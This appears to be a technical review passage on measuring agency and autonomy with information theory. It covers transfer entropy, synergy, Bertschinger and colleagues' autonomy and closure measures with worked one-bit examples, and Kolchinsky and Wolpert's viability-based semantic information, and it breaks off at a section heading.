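# Measuring agency with information theory: autonomy, meaningful information and goal-directedness

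## Information, agents and environments

In the informal sense common in artificial life research, an agent is an autonomous system that acts on its environment to fulfil its goals. Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022) give this definition in *Hybrid Life* and complain that scientists have mostly either ignored autonomy, action and goals or borrowed these ideas from everyday psychology. Everyday psychology works well enough for a bird or a stone, but it is less helpful for a bacterium or a robot and no help for a sample from an alien planet. Researchers in artificial life, complex systems and nonequilibrium physics (the physics of systems that flows of energy or matter keep away from equilibrium) have therefore looked for a way to tell whether a system is an agent, and to what degree, using only its dynamics, meaning the rules that govern how the states of the system and its environment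 change over time.

Meaningful information is easier to define if the system's goal is stated first. Economists, game theorists and statisticians usually assume that a system maximises some utility and count information as meaningful if it helps the system do so, as tomorrow's share prices would help a trader. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that the information then has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal, not for the system. Biologists can take the goal from evolution instead. A frog snaps at small black spots because, for its ancestors, such spots tended to be flies, so on this account the spot refers to a fly. But this account requires a history of natural selection, which a robot or a synthetic organism may lack, and it makes meaning depend on the system's past rather than its current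 behaviour.

### The perception-action loop

Most of this work divides the world into a system and its environment and lets the two influence each other in discrete time steps. Below, $X$ is the system's state, $Y$ the environment's state, $S$ the system's sensor reading and $A$ its action, and a subscript gives the time step. One turn of the perception-action loop then runs like this:

1. The environment's state $Y_t$ sets the sensor reading $S_t$.
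2. The system's state $X_t$ sets the action $A_t$.
3. The reading $S_t$, together with $X_t$, sets the system's next state $X_{t+1}$.
4. The action $A_t$, together with $Y_t$, sets the environment's next state $Y_{t+1}$, and the loop starts again.

Any of these steps may involve chance. For a bacterium that swims towards food, $Y$ would include the sugar in the water and the cell's position in it, $S$ would be the state of its receptors, $X$ its internal chemistry, and $A$ the movement of its flagella.

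Authors draw the loop slightly differently. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, distinguish a memoryless agent, whose action depends only on its current reading, from one that carries information about its past. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) adds an arrow from the action to the agent's memory, because an agent that acts partly at random cannot tell what it did from its earlier memory alone. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) compares several published loops with its own and traces the differences mainly to how each models the inside of the agent.

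The agent and the environment influence each other only through the sensor and the action. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) includes a theorem that, from two interacting processes, one can extract a sensor variable that captures all of the environment's influence on the agent and an action variable that captures all of the agent's influence on the environment, without adding new dynamics. One can therefore also leave out $S$ and $A$ and describe the system by the probability of $X_{t+1}$ given $X_t$ and $Y_t$, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert do.

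### Counting in bits

Information theory suits the task because it needs only probabilities and makes no assumption about what the states are. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another. With $H(X|Y)$ for the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known,

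$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

$X$ and $Y$ share 1 bit of mutual information if $X$ copies a fair bit $Y$, and none if they are independent coin flips. Swapping $X$ and $Y$ doesn't change their mutual information, so it has no direction.

Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for an observer who already knows a further variable $Z$:

$$I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) - H(X|Y,Z)$$

If $X$ and $Y$ both copy a fair random bit $Z$, they share 1 bit of information, but given $Z$ they share none, because knowing $Z$ removes all uncertainty about both.

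Transfer entropy applies this to time. It is the information that the environment's present state gives about the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state gives:

$$T_{Y\to X} = I(X_{t+1};Y_t|X_t)$$

A system that copies a fresh fair bit from its environment at every step receives 1 bit of transfer entropy per step, while a system that keeps one bit forever receives none. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) describes transfer entropy as the nonlinear counterpart of Granger causality, a test of whether one time series helps to forecast another.

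Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) to separate information that two systems exchange from information they share because of a common past or input. One of his tests used a row of 100 chaotic units, each influencing only the next. At one coupling strength, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbours then shared 1 bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy was 0 because nothing new passed between them. His general definition conditions on several past states of the receiving system, which is necessary whenever states before the present one also help predict the next.

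Channel capacity, last, is the most information that a channel can carry when one is free to choose its input. For the channel from actions to later sensor readings,

$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t;S_{t+1})$$

If a system can set one two-way switch and its sensor reads the switch's position perfectly, the channel from its actions to its sensor has a capacity of 1 bit. The capacity is still 1 bit if the system never touches the switch, but the mutual information between action and reading is then 0.

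### Synergy

The conditional mutual information $I(X;Y|Z)$ is not, in general, what $X$ and $Y$ share minus the part due to $Z$. The standard counterexample is exclusive-or, the operation that returns 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match.

Suppose the environment supplies a fresh fair bit $Y_t$ at each step, and the system's next state $X_{t+1}$ is the exclusive-or of $X_t$ and $Y_t$. Knowing either $X_t$ or $Y_t$ alone leaves $X_{t+1}$ completely uncertain, but knowing both determines it. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) works through this case and finds a transfer entropy of 1 bit from the environment to the system, which could be misread as one bit flowing in from the environment alone. If the calculation starts from the environment's bit instead, the whole bit seems to come from the system's own past. Information that two sources give only jointly, like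 this bit, is called synergy.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two sources give about a target into four parts: what only the first gives, what only the second gives, what both give (redundancy), and what they give only in combination (synergy). With exclusive-or, all the information is synergy. Their worked example has all four parts. A target takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability; one source shows whether it is 2, and the other shows whether it is 1. Of the total of about 1.58 bits, each source uniquely gives a third of a bit, about 0.58 bits are redundant, and the remaining third of a bit is synergy, because only the two sources together can show that the value is 0.

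In these terms, the mutual information between the environment and the system's next state is the environment's unique part plus the redundant part. Transfer entropy also conditions on the system's own state, which removes the redundant part and adds the synergy. Because it includes the synergy, transfer entropy can be large even when no information flows from one place to another. It can also miss an influence entirely. If two independent fair-bit processes in the environment set the system's state by exclusive-or, the transfer entropy from each is 0, though together they fully determine that state.

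How much a system determines itself depends on whether we attribute the synergistic information to the system, to the environment, or to neither. Probability theory does not settle that choice, which is a difficulty for a theory of agency. The decomposition does not yet settle it either, since James and colleagues note that no measure of unique information is broadly accepted.

### Observing and intervening

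Schreiber also applied his measure to the heart rate and breath rate of a sleeping patient with apnea. He found more information passing from heart to breath than in the other direction, over a good range of scales. He added that both signals might be responding to a common external trigger. Recording more of the same two signals cannot rule that out, but an intervention would, by setting one variable from outside and recording what follows. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) distinguishes how much knowing the source helps to predict the destination from how much changing the source would alter it.

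The answers can differ widely, as an example from *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) shows. One node generates a fair bit, two relays copy it, and a final node outputs the exclusive-or of the relays. The relays always agree, so the output is always 0.

| Pair of nodes | Observed information | Causal flow under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| One relay and the other relay | 1 bit | 0 bits |
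| First node and output, given one relay | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The two relays always match, but forcing one to a new value does not change the other. The first node and the output appear unrelated because the output never varies. Holding one relay at a fixed value, however, makes the output follow the first node exactly, because one relay normally cancels the influence that passes through the other.

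Lizier and Prokopenko found the same gap in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and update by a fixed rule based on their own state and their two neighbours' states. Under rule 54, the transfer entropy from a cell to its right-hand neighbour averaged 0.080 bits, while the causal flow averaged 0.523 bits. Much of the row is a repeating background pattern, where a cell's own past predicts its next state. The neighbours' states therefore add almost nothing to the prediction, even though changing a neighbour would change the cell.

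Both numbers are correct, and anyone defining a measure of agency has to choose between them. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) points out that quantities computed from observed behaviour depend on the environment in which the system was observed. They are therefore not properties of the system itself. Intervention can put the system into states it never visits on its own and so reveal its mechanism. This requires being able to set those states, knowing the rules well enough to calculate the result, or having data from which, under certain conditions, one can infer the effect of an intervention without performing it. James and colleagues conjecture that Ay and Polani's causal measure also conflates pairwise and joint effects, so intervention may not solve the problem with synergy either.

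### Older ideas of autonomy

Cyberneticians (students of control and feedback in animals and machines) and biologists had views on what makes a system autonomous long before anyone computed these quantities. W. Ross Ashby described an organism as something that keeps a few essential variables, such as body temperature, within limits. The states within those limits are its viable states, and an organism that leaves them permanently is dead. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed autopoiesis, literally self-production, in which a living cell continually makes the components and the membrane that make it a cell. Randall Beer later made parts of this idea mathematically precise, as Baltieri and colleagues recount, using gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid of the cellular automaton Game of Life.

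Autopoiesis fits poorly with the quantities above, though. Collier (2002), in *What is Autonomy?*, argues that early accounts of this kind treated autonomous systems as closed to information, while real ones respond to both external and internal stimuli. For Collier, an autonomous system uses its own information to change itself and its surroundings in ways that help it survive, and its degree of autonomy depends on how its internal organisation compares with the organisation of its interactions with the environment. Autonomy in this sense might be measurable, but he does not specify what to measure. Albantakis (2021) wrote that a rigorous, quantifiable definition of autonomy was still elusive, and divided the notion into self-determination, closure from the environment, and agency in the narrower sense that internal mechanisms produce the actions.

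In this literature, "semantic information" means information that helps a system survive, not the content of a statement. Bar-Hillel and Carnap equated that content with one minus the statement's probability, which makes a contradiction maximally informative. Floridi counts a statement's content as information only if it is true, as Coghill (2025) explains in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*.

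### Five answers

Proposals for measuring agency from dynamics define agency differently. One approach equates it with self-determination, so a system is an agent to the extent that its own earlier states, rather than the environment's, determine its later ones. Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the information a system needs in order to persist, which they find by destroying its correlations with the environment and checking whether a score for its continued existence changes. Work on relevant information keeps an external goal and calculates the least an agent must take in about its environment to reach a given level of success. In research on goal-free drives, an agent maximises some informational property of its perception-action loop, such as the capacity of the channel from its actions to its sensors, and researchers examine whether the resulting behaviour looks purposeful. Others locate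 autonomy in internal causal structure and measure how far the parts of a system constrain one another in ways that would disappear if the system were cut in two.

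## Autonomy as self-determination

A system determines itself if its next state depends on its own present state, and neither the environment nor chance alone determines that next state. A knee that jerks whenever a doctor taps it does not determine itself, because the tap determines the movement. A radioactive atom does not determine itself either, because nothing inside or around it determines when it will decay. A cat that eats a fish when hungry and ignores it when full comes closer, because the fish and the cat's hunger together determine what it does.

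Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) quantified this idea in *Autonomy*. They were surprised that so few researchers had tried to measure autonomy, which many disciplines treat as a basic concept, and they called their own measure tentative.

### Neither fixed nor random

The measure starts from how much the environment leaves open, which is the entropy of the system's next state for an observer who knows the environment's state:

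$$H(X_{t+1}|Y_t)$$

If this entropy is 0, the observer can predict exactly what the system will do next, and the system is heteronomous, meaning that something else rules it. Otherwise, it is non-heteronomous. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* proves that a system is non-heteronomous exactly when it could have done otherwise, meaning that there are two possible histories in which the environment is in the same state at time $t$ but the system's next states differ. With $n$ different next states, the entropy can reach $\log_2 n$ bits.

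Random events could also have gone otherwise, so they count as actions on this definition. The paper accepts that consequence and leaves it to other criteria, possibly goal-directedness, to exclude them. Bertschinger and colleagues exclude them within the measure. They subtract the uncertainty that remains once the observer also knows the system's present state:

$$\text{Aut} = H(X_{t+1}|Y_t) - H(X_{t+1}|X_t,Y_t) = I(X_{t+1};X_t|Y_t)$$

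If the environment determines the next state, both entropies are 0. If the next state is random, both entropies are equally large and cancel. Aut is high only if the environment does not determine the next state but the system's present state does. For a deterministic system the subtracted entropy is 0, so Aut equals the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the environment is known.

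Applying this definition doesn't require specifying what the system is for. The score also varies by degree. A one-bit clock that flips at every step scores 1 bit, and one that fails to flip one time in ten scores 0.53 bits.

The full definition conditions on the environment's history as well as its present state, and the length of that history affects the score of a system with memory. For example, a recorder might store the last two bits of a random environment. An observer who knows only the environment's present bit cannot predict the older bit that the recorder will hold next, but the recorder's present state contains it, so Aut is 1 bit. If the observer knows the environment's last two bits, they can predict the recorder's next state completely, and Aut is 0. In general, a recorder of the last $k$ random bits has an Aut of $k-n$ bits given $n$ steps of history, and 0 once $n$ reaches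 $k$.

*Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a short summary of the work, reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Albantakis asks whether a measure should count memories of the environment towards autonomy. Counting them all would make a tape recorder autonomous, but discounting them all also gives an odd result. If a person avoids a stove because it burned them last year, and the environmental history used to calculate Aut is long enough to include the burn, Aut no longer counts that memory as the person's own contribution. The definition leaves the length of that history to whoever applies it.

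### When the system shapes its environment

Conditioning on the environment treats all the information it shares with the system as coming from the environment. That is reasonable for a weather vane, which has no effect on the wind, but not for a beaver. A beaver floods the valley it lives in, and the water level then predicts part of what the beaver does next. Aut subtracts that part even though the beaver caused the flood.

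For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore drop the environment from the formula and use the information between successive system states:

$$\text{Aut}^* = I(X_{t+1};X_t)$$

They recommend Aut for the opposite case, in which the system cannot influence the environment and the two have no synergistic effect on the system's next state. In an earlier version, a 2006 working paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues had already paired Aut and Aut* in this way and asked whether autonomy might be the defining property of life.

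Most organisms fall between these cases, because they both respond to their surroundings and change them. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) uses these quantities to look for the boundaries of living individuals, and describes Aut and Aut* as two ways of dividing the same regularities. Aut attributes to the environment whatever the environment can explain, while Aut* attributes to the system whatever the system's own state can explain.

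### Closure and the identity between the measures

A system is informationally closed if the environment adds nothing to the prediction of its next state once its present state is known. In other words, the transfer entropy from environment to system is 0:

$$I(X_{t+1};Y_t|X_t) = 0$$

The environment can still affect a closed system, but the system's present state already predicts whatever effect it has, as Krakauer and colleagues point out. They also show that predicting a closed system's future requires no memory of its earlier states. Those states could improve the prediction only through the environment, which adds no information beyond the system's present state.

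A system can be closed in an uninteresting way, by having nothing to do with its environment. Bertschinger and Olbrich therefore defined non-trivial closure, or NTIC, as the information that the environment gives about the system's next state, minus the part that is new to the system:

$$\text{NTIC} = I(X_{t+1};Y_t) - I(X_{t+1};Y_t|X_t)$$

The identity that connects these quantities is

$$\text{Aut}^* + I(X_{t+1};Y_t|X_t) = \text{Aut} + I(X_{t+1};Y_t)$$

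To prove it, take everything that the system and environment together reveal about the system's next state:

$$I(X_{t+1};X_t,Y_t) = H(X_{t+1}) - H(X_{t+1}|X_t,Y_t)$$

Adding and subtracting $H(X_{t+1}|X_t)$ on the right gives

$$[H(X_{t+1}) - H(X_{t+1}|X_t)] + [H(X_{t+1}|X_t) - H(X_{t+1}|X_t,Y_t)]$$

which is Aut* plus the transfer entropy. Adding and subtracting $H(X_{t+1}|Y_t)$ instead gives

$$[H(X_{t+1}) - H(X_{t+1}|Y_t)] + [H(X_{t+1}|Y_t) - H(X_{t+1}|X_t,Y_t)]$$

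which is $I(X_{t+1};Y_t)$ plus Aut. Both sums equal the same total, so they equal each other. Rearranging the identity gives $\text{NTIC} = \text{Aut}^* - \text{Aut}$. Non-trivial closure is therefore also the size of the disagreement between the two measures of autonomy. The proof does not depend on $Y_t$ being a single time step, so the identity also holds for longer histories of the environment.

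Bertschinger and colleagues suggested that non-trivial closure might capture what it means for a system to model its environment, whether or not the system contains anything recognisable as a representation. In *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, Biehl and Kanai (2020) explored this idea in a case where the modelling is explicit. They studied the numbers that a Bayesian learner updates as it infers the distribution behind a stream of independent random data, such as the rolls of a loaded die.

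Masumori and Ikegami (2023), in *Spiking neural networks produce informational closure by stimulus avoidance*, report experiments in which networks of simulated neurons that learn to avoid stimulation develop informational closure. This is weaker evidence of modelling than non-trivial closure, because a network could also become closed by cutting itself off from its surroundings.

### Five one-bit systems

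Five simple systems show how much the measures can differ. Each system has a state of 0 or 1, and the observer looks at a random moment, so a clock is equally likely to be in either state. Each calculation conditions on one past state of the environment. The environment is an independent fair bit at every step in the first four rows and alternates between 0 and 1 in the last.

| System | Aut | Aut* | Information from environment about next state | Transfer entropy from environment | NTIC |
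|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier: takes the environment's last bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock: flips its own state | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin: takes a random state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of its own state and the environment's bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| Copier of an alternating environment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By both Aut and Aut*, only the clock is self-determining, because the copier is heteronomous and the coin is random.

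Exclusive-or shows why Bertschinger and colleagues restrict Aut to cases without synergy. Neither the system's bit nor the environment's bit alone reveals anything about the system's next state, but together they determine it. The system's own contribution is therefore 0 bits by Aut* and 1 bit by Aut, which makes non-trivial closure -1. A longer history doesn't help, because the environment's bits never reveal the system's starting bit.

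The measures disagree in the opposite direction for the alternating copier. The environment's bit determines the system's next state, so Aut is 0. But because the environment alternates, the system's present state also predicts its next state perfectly, and Aut* is 1. Although the environment drives the system at every step, its bit adds no information about the next state once the present state is known, and non-trivial closure is +1.

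An observer who records only each system's states could not detect these differences. The clock and the alternating copier both produce 0, 1, 0, 1, and the other three systems all produce sequences that look like fair coin flips. The scores differ because the systems relate differently to their environments.

In Williams and Beer's decomposition, Aut is the information that only the system's state gives, plus the synergy. Aut* is the information that only the system's state gives, plus the redundancy. NTIC is therefore redundancy minus synergy. The clock's bit is unique to the system, the copier's bit is unique to the environment, the exclusive-or's bit is synergy and the alternating copier's bit is redundancy. Krakauer and colleagues write that non-trivial closure should be high where an individual and its environment have complex synergistic relationships. This is hard to reconcile with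 the formula, because synergy lowers NTIC.

Albantakis also notes that a system can have a large NTIC and still receive a lot of information from its environment. Suppose the alternating copier gains a second bit that copies a random part of the environment. Its NTIC is still 1, but it now receives 1 bit of new information per step, so it is no longer informationally closed.

### Setting the system's state by intervention

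Suppose we reverse the alternating copier, so that the system is a clock and the environment copies it one step late. The recorded states are the same as before, with system and environment alternating and always opposite, so Aut is still 0 and Aut* is still 1. The system now drives the environment, rather than the other way round, but no calculation from the recorded states could distinguish the two cases.

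Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of autonomy for cases where the researcher knows how the parts influence one another. The researcher intervenes by setting the system's present state independently of the environment, then measures how much this state reveals about the next one. If the system copies the environment, setting its state does not affect its next state, and causal autonomy is 0. If the system is a clock, its next state is the opposite of the state that was set, and causal autonomy is 1. The causal versions of Aut and Aut* now agree in both cases.

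Causal autonomy also depends on how often each state is set. Bertschinger and colleagues use the frequencies with which the system visits its states, while a related measure, effective information, weights all states equally. Take a switch that never changes position and is on in one run out of a hundred. With the observed frequencies, its causal autonomy is about 0.08 bits, because the switch is nearly always off and there is little to predict. With equal frequencies it is 1 bit. Albantakis describes effective information as the constraints that the system as a whole exerts on itself, independent of its environment and of what it was observed to do. The 2008 measure uses observed frequencies, so it still depends partly on the conditions in which the researcher found the system.

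The causal versions of Aut and Aut*, which use interventions, still disagree when the system's next state is the exclusive-or of its own bit and the environment's bit. If the environment's bit is known, setting the system's bit determines the next state, so the causal version of Aut is 1. If the environment's bit is unknown, setting the system's bit reveals nothing about the next state, so the causal version of Aut* is 0. The measures disagree because the two bits cause the next state in combination, and Bertschinger and colleagues concede that one cannot attribute it to the system or the environment alone.

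Synergy also occurs in systems other than exclusive-or, even in a simple mixture of outside influence and memory. If a system at each step has an even chance of copying the environment's random bit or keeping its own, Aut is 0.31 bits and Aut* is 0.19. Aut is larger because the two bits together give more information about the next state than the sum of what each gives alone, since the next state is certain when they match and uncertain when they differ.

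Albantakis suggests information decomposition as a solution, as do Krakauer and colleagues, but researchers would still have to agree on how to calculate the synergy and whether to attribute it to the system.

### Automata, a moving agent, gliders and a membrane

Bertschinger and colleagues evaluated their measure on simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders in the Game of Life, and a tessellation automaton (a grid model of autopoiesis). In the later examples, it becomes progressively harder to say what counts as the system. For a simple automaton, the researcher specifies the states of the system and its environment in advance. Aut works best when the system has no influence on its environment, but a moving agent violates this condition because its movement changes what it encounters next.

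A glider is a pattern of five live cells that goes through four shapes and reappears one cell further along the diagonal, so its cells change over time. To handle such cases, *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* defines action and perception for patterns spread over space and time, which may occupy different cells at each step, rather than for a fixed set of variables.

If the system's state is the glider's shape, ignoring its position, then Aut and Aut* are both 2 bits for a glider crossing an empty grid. This is because its surroundings never change, its current shape determines the next one, and its four possible shapes are equally likely. A clock with four positions gets the same score. The surroundings begin to affect the glider's next shape only when it meets other live cells.

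Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, set out to characterise every interaction a glider can have with its environment. His account includes whether the glider survives an encounter, while Aut has no term for survival. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies information measures of under-determination by the environment and self-determination to the Game of Life. These measures closely resemble the two entropies in Aut.

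Varela, Maturana and Uribe published the tessellation automaton in 1974. In it, a catalyst turns particles of raw material into links, which join into a closed membrane around the catalyst. Links occasionally decay, and new ones fill the gaps. In a doctoral thesis, Dias treats the automaton as a model of how a cell repairs its membrane and argues, contrary to Collier, that information is essential to autopoietic theory.

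The automaton is a hard test for a measure of autonomy because it keeps its organisation while replacing its parts. Aut measures how well the membrane's present state predicts its next one. It has no term for whether the system made the parts itself, although Varela and colleagues built the automaton to show this self-production.

The tests led Bertschinger and colleagues to doubt their assumption that one can divide the world into a system and its environment without much thought. They also concluded that attributing control, or deciding who is responsible for an observed effect, is a problem in its own right.

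### Autonomy by forecasting

Seth (2010), in *Measuring Autonomy and Emergence via Granger Causality*, offers an alternative that is easier to calculate from continuous data, such as recordings of neural activity. His measure, G-autonomy, is based on linear forecasting. One forecasts a variable from the past of its environment, then forecasts it again with its own past added, and compares the errors:

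$$\text{G-autonomy} = \ln\frac{\text{variance of error without the variable's own past}}{\text{variance of error with it}}$$

G-autonomy has the same structure as Aut, with forecast error in place of entropy. If all variables follow a joint normal distribution, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, because the entropy of a normal variable depends only on its variance. Seth applied G-autonomy to simulated predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased it.

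Linear forecasting makes the measure practical, but it misses synergy of the exclusive-or kind, in which neither bit is correlated with the outcome. Adding the system's past then doesn't improve the linear forecast, so G-autonomy is 0 while Aut is 1. For a perfect clock, G-autonomy is infinite because the forecast that uses the clock's own past makes no errors.

### The trouble with clocks

A clock next to a random environment gets the highest Aut possible for a system with its number of states. A clock with 60 positions scores about 5.9 bits, while the cat from the start of this section could score at most 1 bit if hunger and fullness were its only states. Yet nobody thinks the clock is trying to do anything, or that it is more of an agent than the cat.

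Also requiring non-trivial closure would exclude this clock, which has no relationship with its environment, but not every clock. Suppose the clock runs in step with the rising and setting of the sun. The sun's position then predicts the clock's next state, and the clock's own state predicts it equally well, so the clock has non-trivial closure. If non-trivial closure amounts to modelling, as has been suggested, the clock models the sun, which is perhaps not absurd but does not give it a purpose. Its Aut also drops to 0, even though its mechanism has not changed. The causal version of Aut correctly reflects that the clock still runs itself, so it is again at its maximum.

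Aut and Aut* can also score a self-maintaining system too low. Neither can exceed the entropy of the system's next state, so a system that never changes state scores 0. If $X$ were a body temperature that an animal held perfectly constant, Aut would be 0, however much work the animal did to hold it there. The score would rise only if the temperature began to vary and its present value helped predict its next one. Including the animal's metabolism in $X$ might produce a high score, but that score would reflect the varied activity inside the animal, not its success in keeping its temperature constant.

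One can defend the measure as a necessary but not sufficient condition for agency. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* treats autonomy this way, as one of several requirements that separate agents from other processes. In that paper, actions need not have a purpose, and a formal definition of goal-directedness remains to be found. On this reading, the clock meets the autonomy requirement but has not yet been assessed for goal-directedness. Bertschinger and colleagues' modest description of their proposal is compatible with this. The defence is less convincing for an animal with a perfectly stable temperature, since a necessary condition for agency should not exclude systems that plainly regulate themselves.

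Other researchers would say the measure starts from the wrong idea of autonomy. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, reviewed the uses of the term in artificial life and found no agreement on what defines it. They distinguish behavioural autonomy, which concerns what a system does, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how it comes to exist as a system. Aut measures behavioural autonomy, because it depends only on sequences of states.

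Di Paolo and Iizuka, in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, take the constitutive view that autonomous systems result from processes that sustain themselves and establish the system's identity in precarious conditions, where the system could cease to exist. A clock does not meet this definition because it does nothing to keep itself in existence. Di Paolo and Iizuka add that an autonomous system may at times be very open to external demands, such as when it abandons what it is doing to respond to something new. Its next state may then depend mostly on the environment, which would make Aut low.

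## Meaningful information as what a system needs to keep existing

A bacterium that swims towards sugar uses information about its surroundings to stay alive, while a clock would last just as long without any. Aut does not measure this difference, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert built their theory on it. They start from syntactic information, which is any statistical correlation between a system and its environment. Semantic information is the part of this information that the system needs to keep existing.

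On this account, neither a scientist nor evolutionary history has to supply the goal. Under teleosemantics, the philosophical account that takes the goal from natural selection, a frog that a chemist assembled this morning would have no meaningful information, even if it caught flies exactly as other frogs do. Kolchinsky and Wolpert can say that it has some, because their definition depends only on how a system and its environment behave from now on. They took the idea that self-maintenance is a system's own goal from earlier work on autonomous agents, where nobody had proposed a way to measure the amount of meaningful information.

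Counting them takes five steps:

1. Divide the world into a system $X$ and an environment $Y$.
2. Choose a timescale $\tau$ and a starting distribution $p(x_0,y_0)$, which gives the probability of each combination of system and environment states at time 0.
3. Choose a viability function, a number saying how far the system still exists at time $\tau$.
4. Scramble the correlations between $X$ and $Y$ to varying degrees, let both run until $\tau$, and record the viability each time.
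5. Find the smallest amount of correlation that leaves the viability unchanged.

The timescale has to be one over which information can affect survival. For people, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest anything from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest human reaction time, to about 100 years.

### A number for staying in existence

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of the system's state as its viability:

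$$V = -H(X_\tau) = \sum_{x_\tau} p(x_\tau)\log_2 p(x_\tau)$$

This entropy is a property of a probability distribution, not of an individual. In a large population of bacteria, for example, it measures how widely their states are spread at time $\tau$. Living bacteria are all arranged in much the same way, but dead ones can be arranged in vastly more ways. If many of them die, the population's states spread out, so its entropy rises and its viability falls.

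One reason for the choice is that physicists already know how entropy relates to heat and work, so they can compare the benefit of information with its cost. The other is that high entropy rules out survival. Suppose a system has $n$ possible states, of which only $m$ are viable, and let $q$ be the probability that it is in a viable one. Whether it is viable is a yes-or-no question, which accounts for at most 1 bit of its entropy. The exact state accounts for at most $\log_2 m$ further bits if the system is viable and at most $\log_2 n$ if it isn't, so

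$$H(X) \le 1 + q\log_2 m + (1-q)\log_2 n$$

Rearranging this, and dropping the 1 because it is negligible when viable states are rare enough, gives

$$q \lesssim \frac{\log_2 n - H(X)}{\log_2 n - \log_2 m}$$

A system of 100 on-off switches has $2^{100}$ possible states. Suppose $2^{10}$ of them are viable. If the system's entropy is 55 bits, it is viable at most about half the time, and if its entropy is 91 bits, at most about a tenth of the time. These limits are the same whichever states are viable. For the bacterium *E. coli*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of its atoms outnumber the living ones by a factor of about $2^{46,000,000}$. By the same bound, if half the cells in a population are to be alive, its entropy must be at least about 23 million bits below the maximum.

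Low entropy is therefore necessary for survival but not sufficient, because a system could reliably settle into a single state that is not viable. If every bacterium in a population died and froze in the same arrangement, the population would have an entropy of 0 and, by this measure, the highest possible viability. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that a system keeps its identity. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a human who turned into a rhinoceros would lose nothing by this measure. They say that whether this is a fault depends on what one means by self-maintenance.

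Other viability functions avoid these problems but have their own. The most direct is the probability that the system is in a viable state, but this requires knowing which states are viable, and nobody can list them for *E. coli*. Another is the system's distance from thermodynamic equilibrium, which also measures how much work one could extract from it, but this distance often has no definite value. A Bénard cell, a layer of fluid that forms rolling currents when heated from below, touches a hot body and a cold one at once, so it has no equilibrium state. One could instead measure the flows that sustain such a system, but their size has no clear relation to how well the system maintains itself. For simulated creatures, counting deaths directly is easier, and *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) uses a forager's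 expected lifetime. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the choice of viability function to the scientist.

### Rocks, hurricanes and birds

Scrambling is an intervention that destroys some or all of the correlation between a system and its environment. A full scramble replaces the starting distribution with one in which the two are independent:

$$p(x_0,y_0) \;\to\; p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$$

Each system state and each environment state is as common as before, but chance now decides which goes with which. The researcher runs the same dynamics from both starting distributions and compares the results at time $\tau$. The difference is the viability value of the information:

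$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with three thought experiments. The first is about rocks lying in fields over one year. Swapping the rocks between fields scrambles the information, but a rock is no more likely to crumble in one field than in another, so $\Delta V$ is close to 0.

By contrast, the information that food-storing birds in a forest have about their environment has a high value over the same one-year period. At the start, each bird has hidden its food and remembers where. Scrambling puts each bird in a random environment, where its memories no longer match the hiding places, so more birds starve.

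Unlike a rock, a hurricane exists only as long as energy flows through it, from the warm sea to the cold air above. But if a hurricane over the Caribbean in summer is moved to another stretch of warm sea under cold air, it will be in much the same condition an hour later, so its information also has a low value. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, use the hurricane to distinguish their view of life from views based on energy alone, because it may keep itself out of equilibrium without any semantic information.

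However, the hurricane's low value depends on a starting distribution in which every environment is warm. If the distribution instead covered all the world's oceans over a week, a hurricane's presence would be correlated with sea temperature, because hurricanes occur over warm water. A full scramble would put some hurricanes over cold water, where they would break up. The correlation could then count as valuable, even though the hurricane itself had not changed.

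$\Delta V$ can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if its senses gave it no information. Philosophers have argued that meaning must allow for a state to misrepresent the world, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat negative values as their version of misrepresentation. Their measure also meets a second philosophical requirement, that meaning should run in one direction. A bacterium has semantic information about the sugar solution it swims in, but the solution has none about the bacterium. Mutual information is the same in both directions, but $\Delta V$ is not, because it depends only on the viability of the system.

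### Which bits matter

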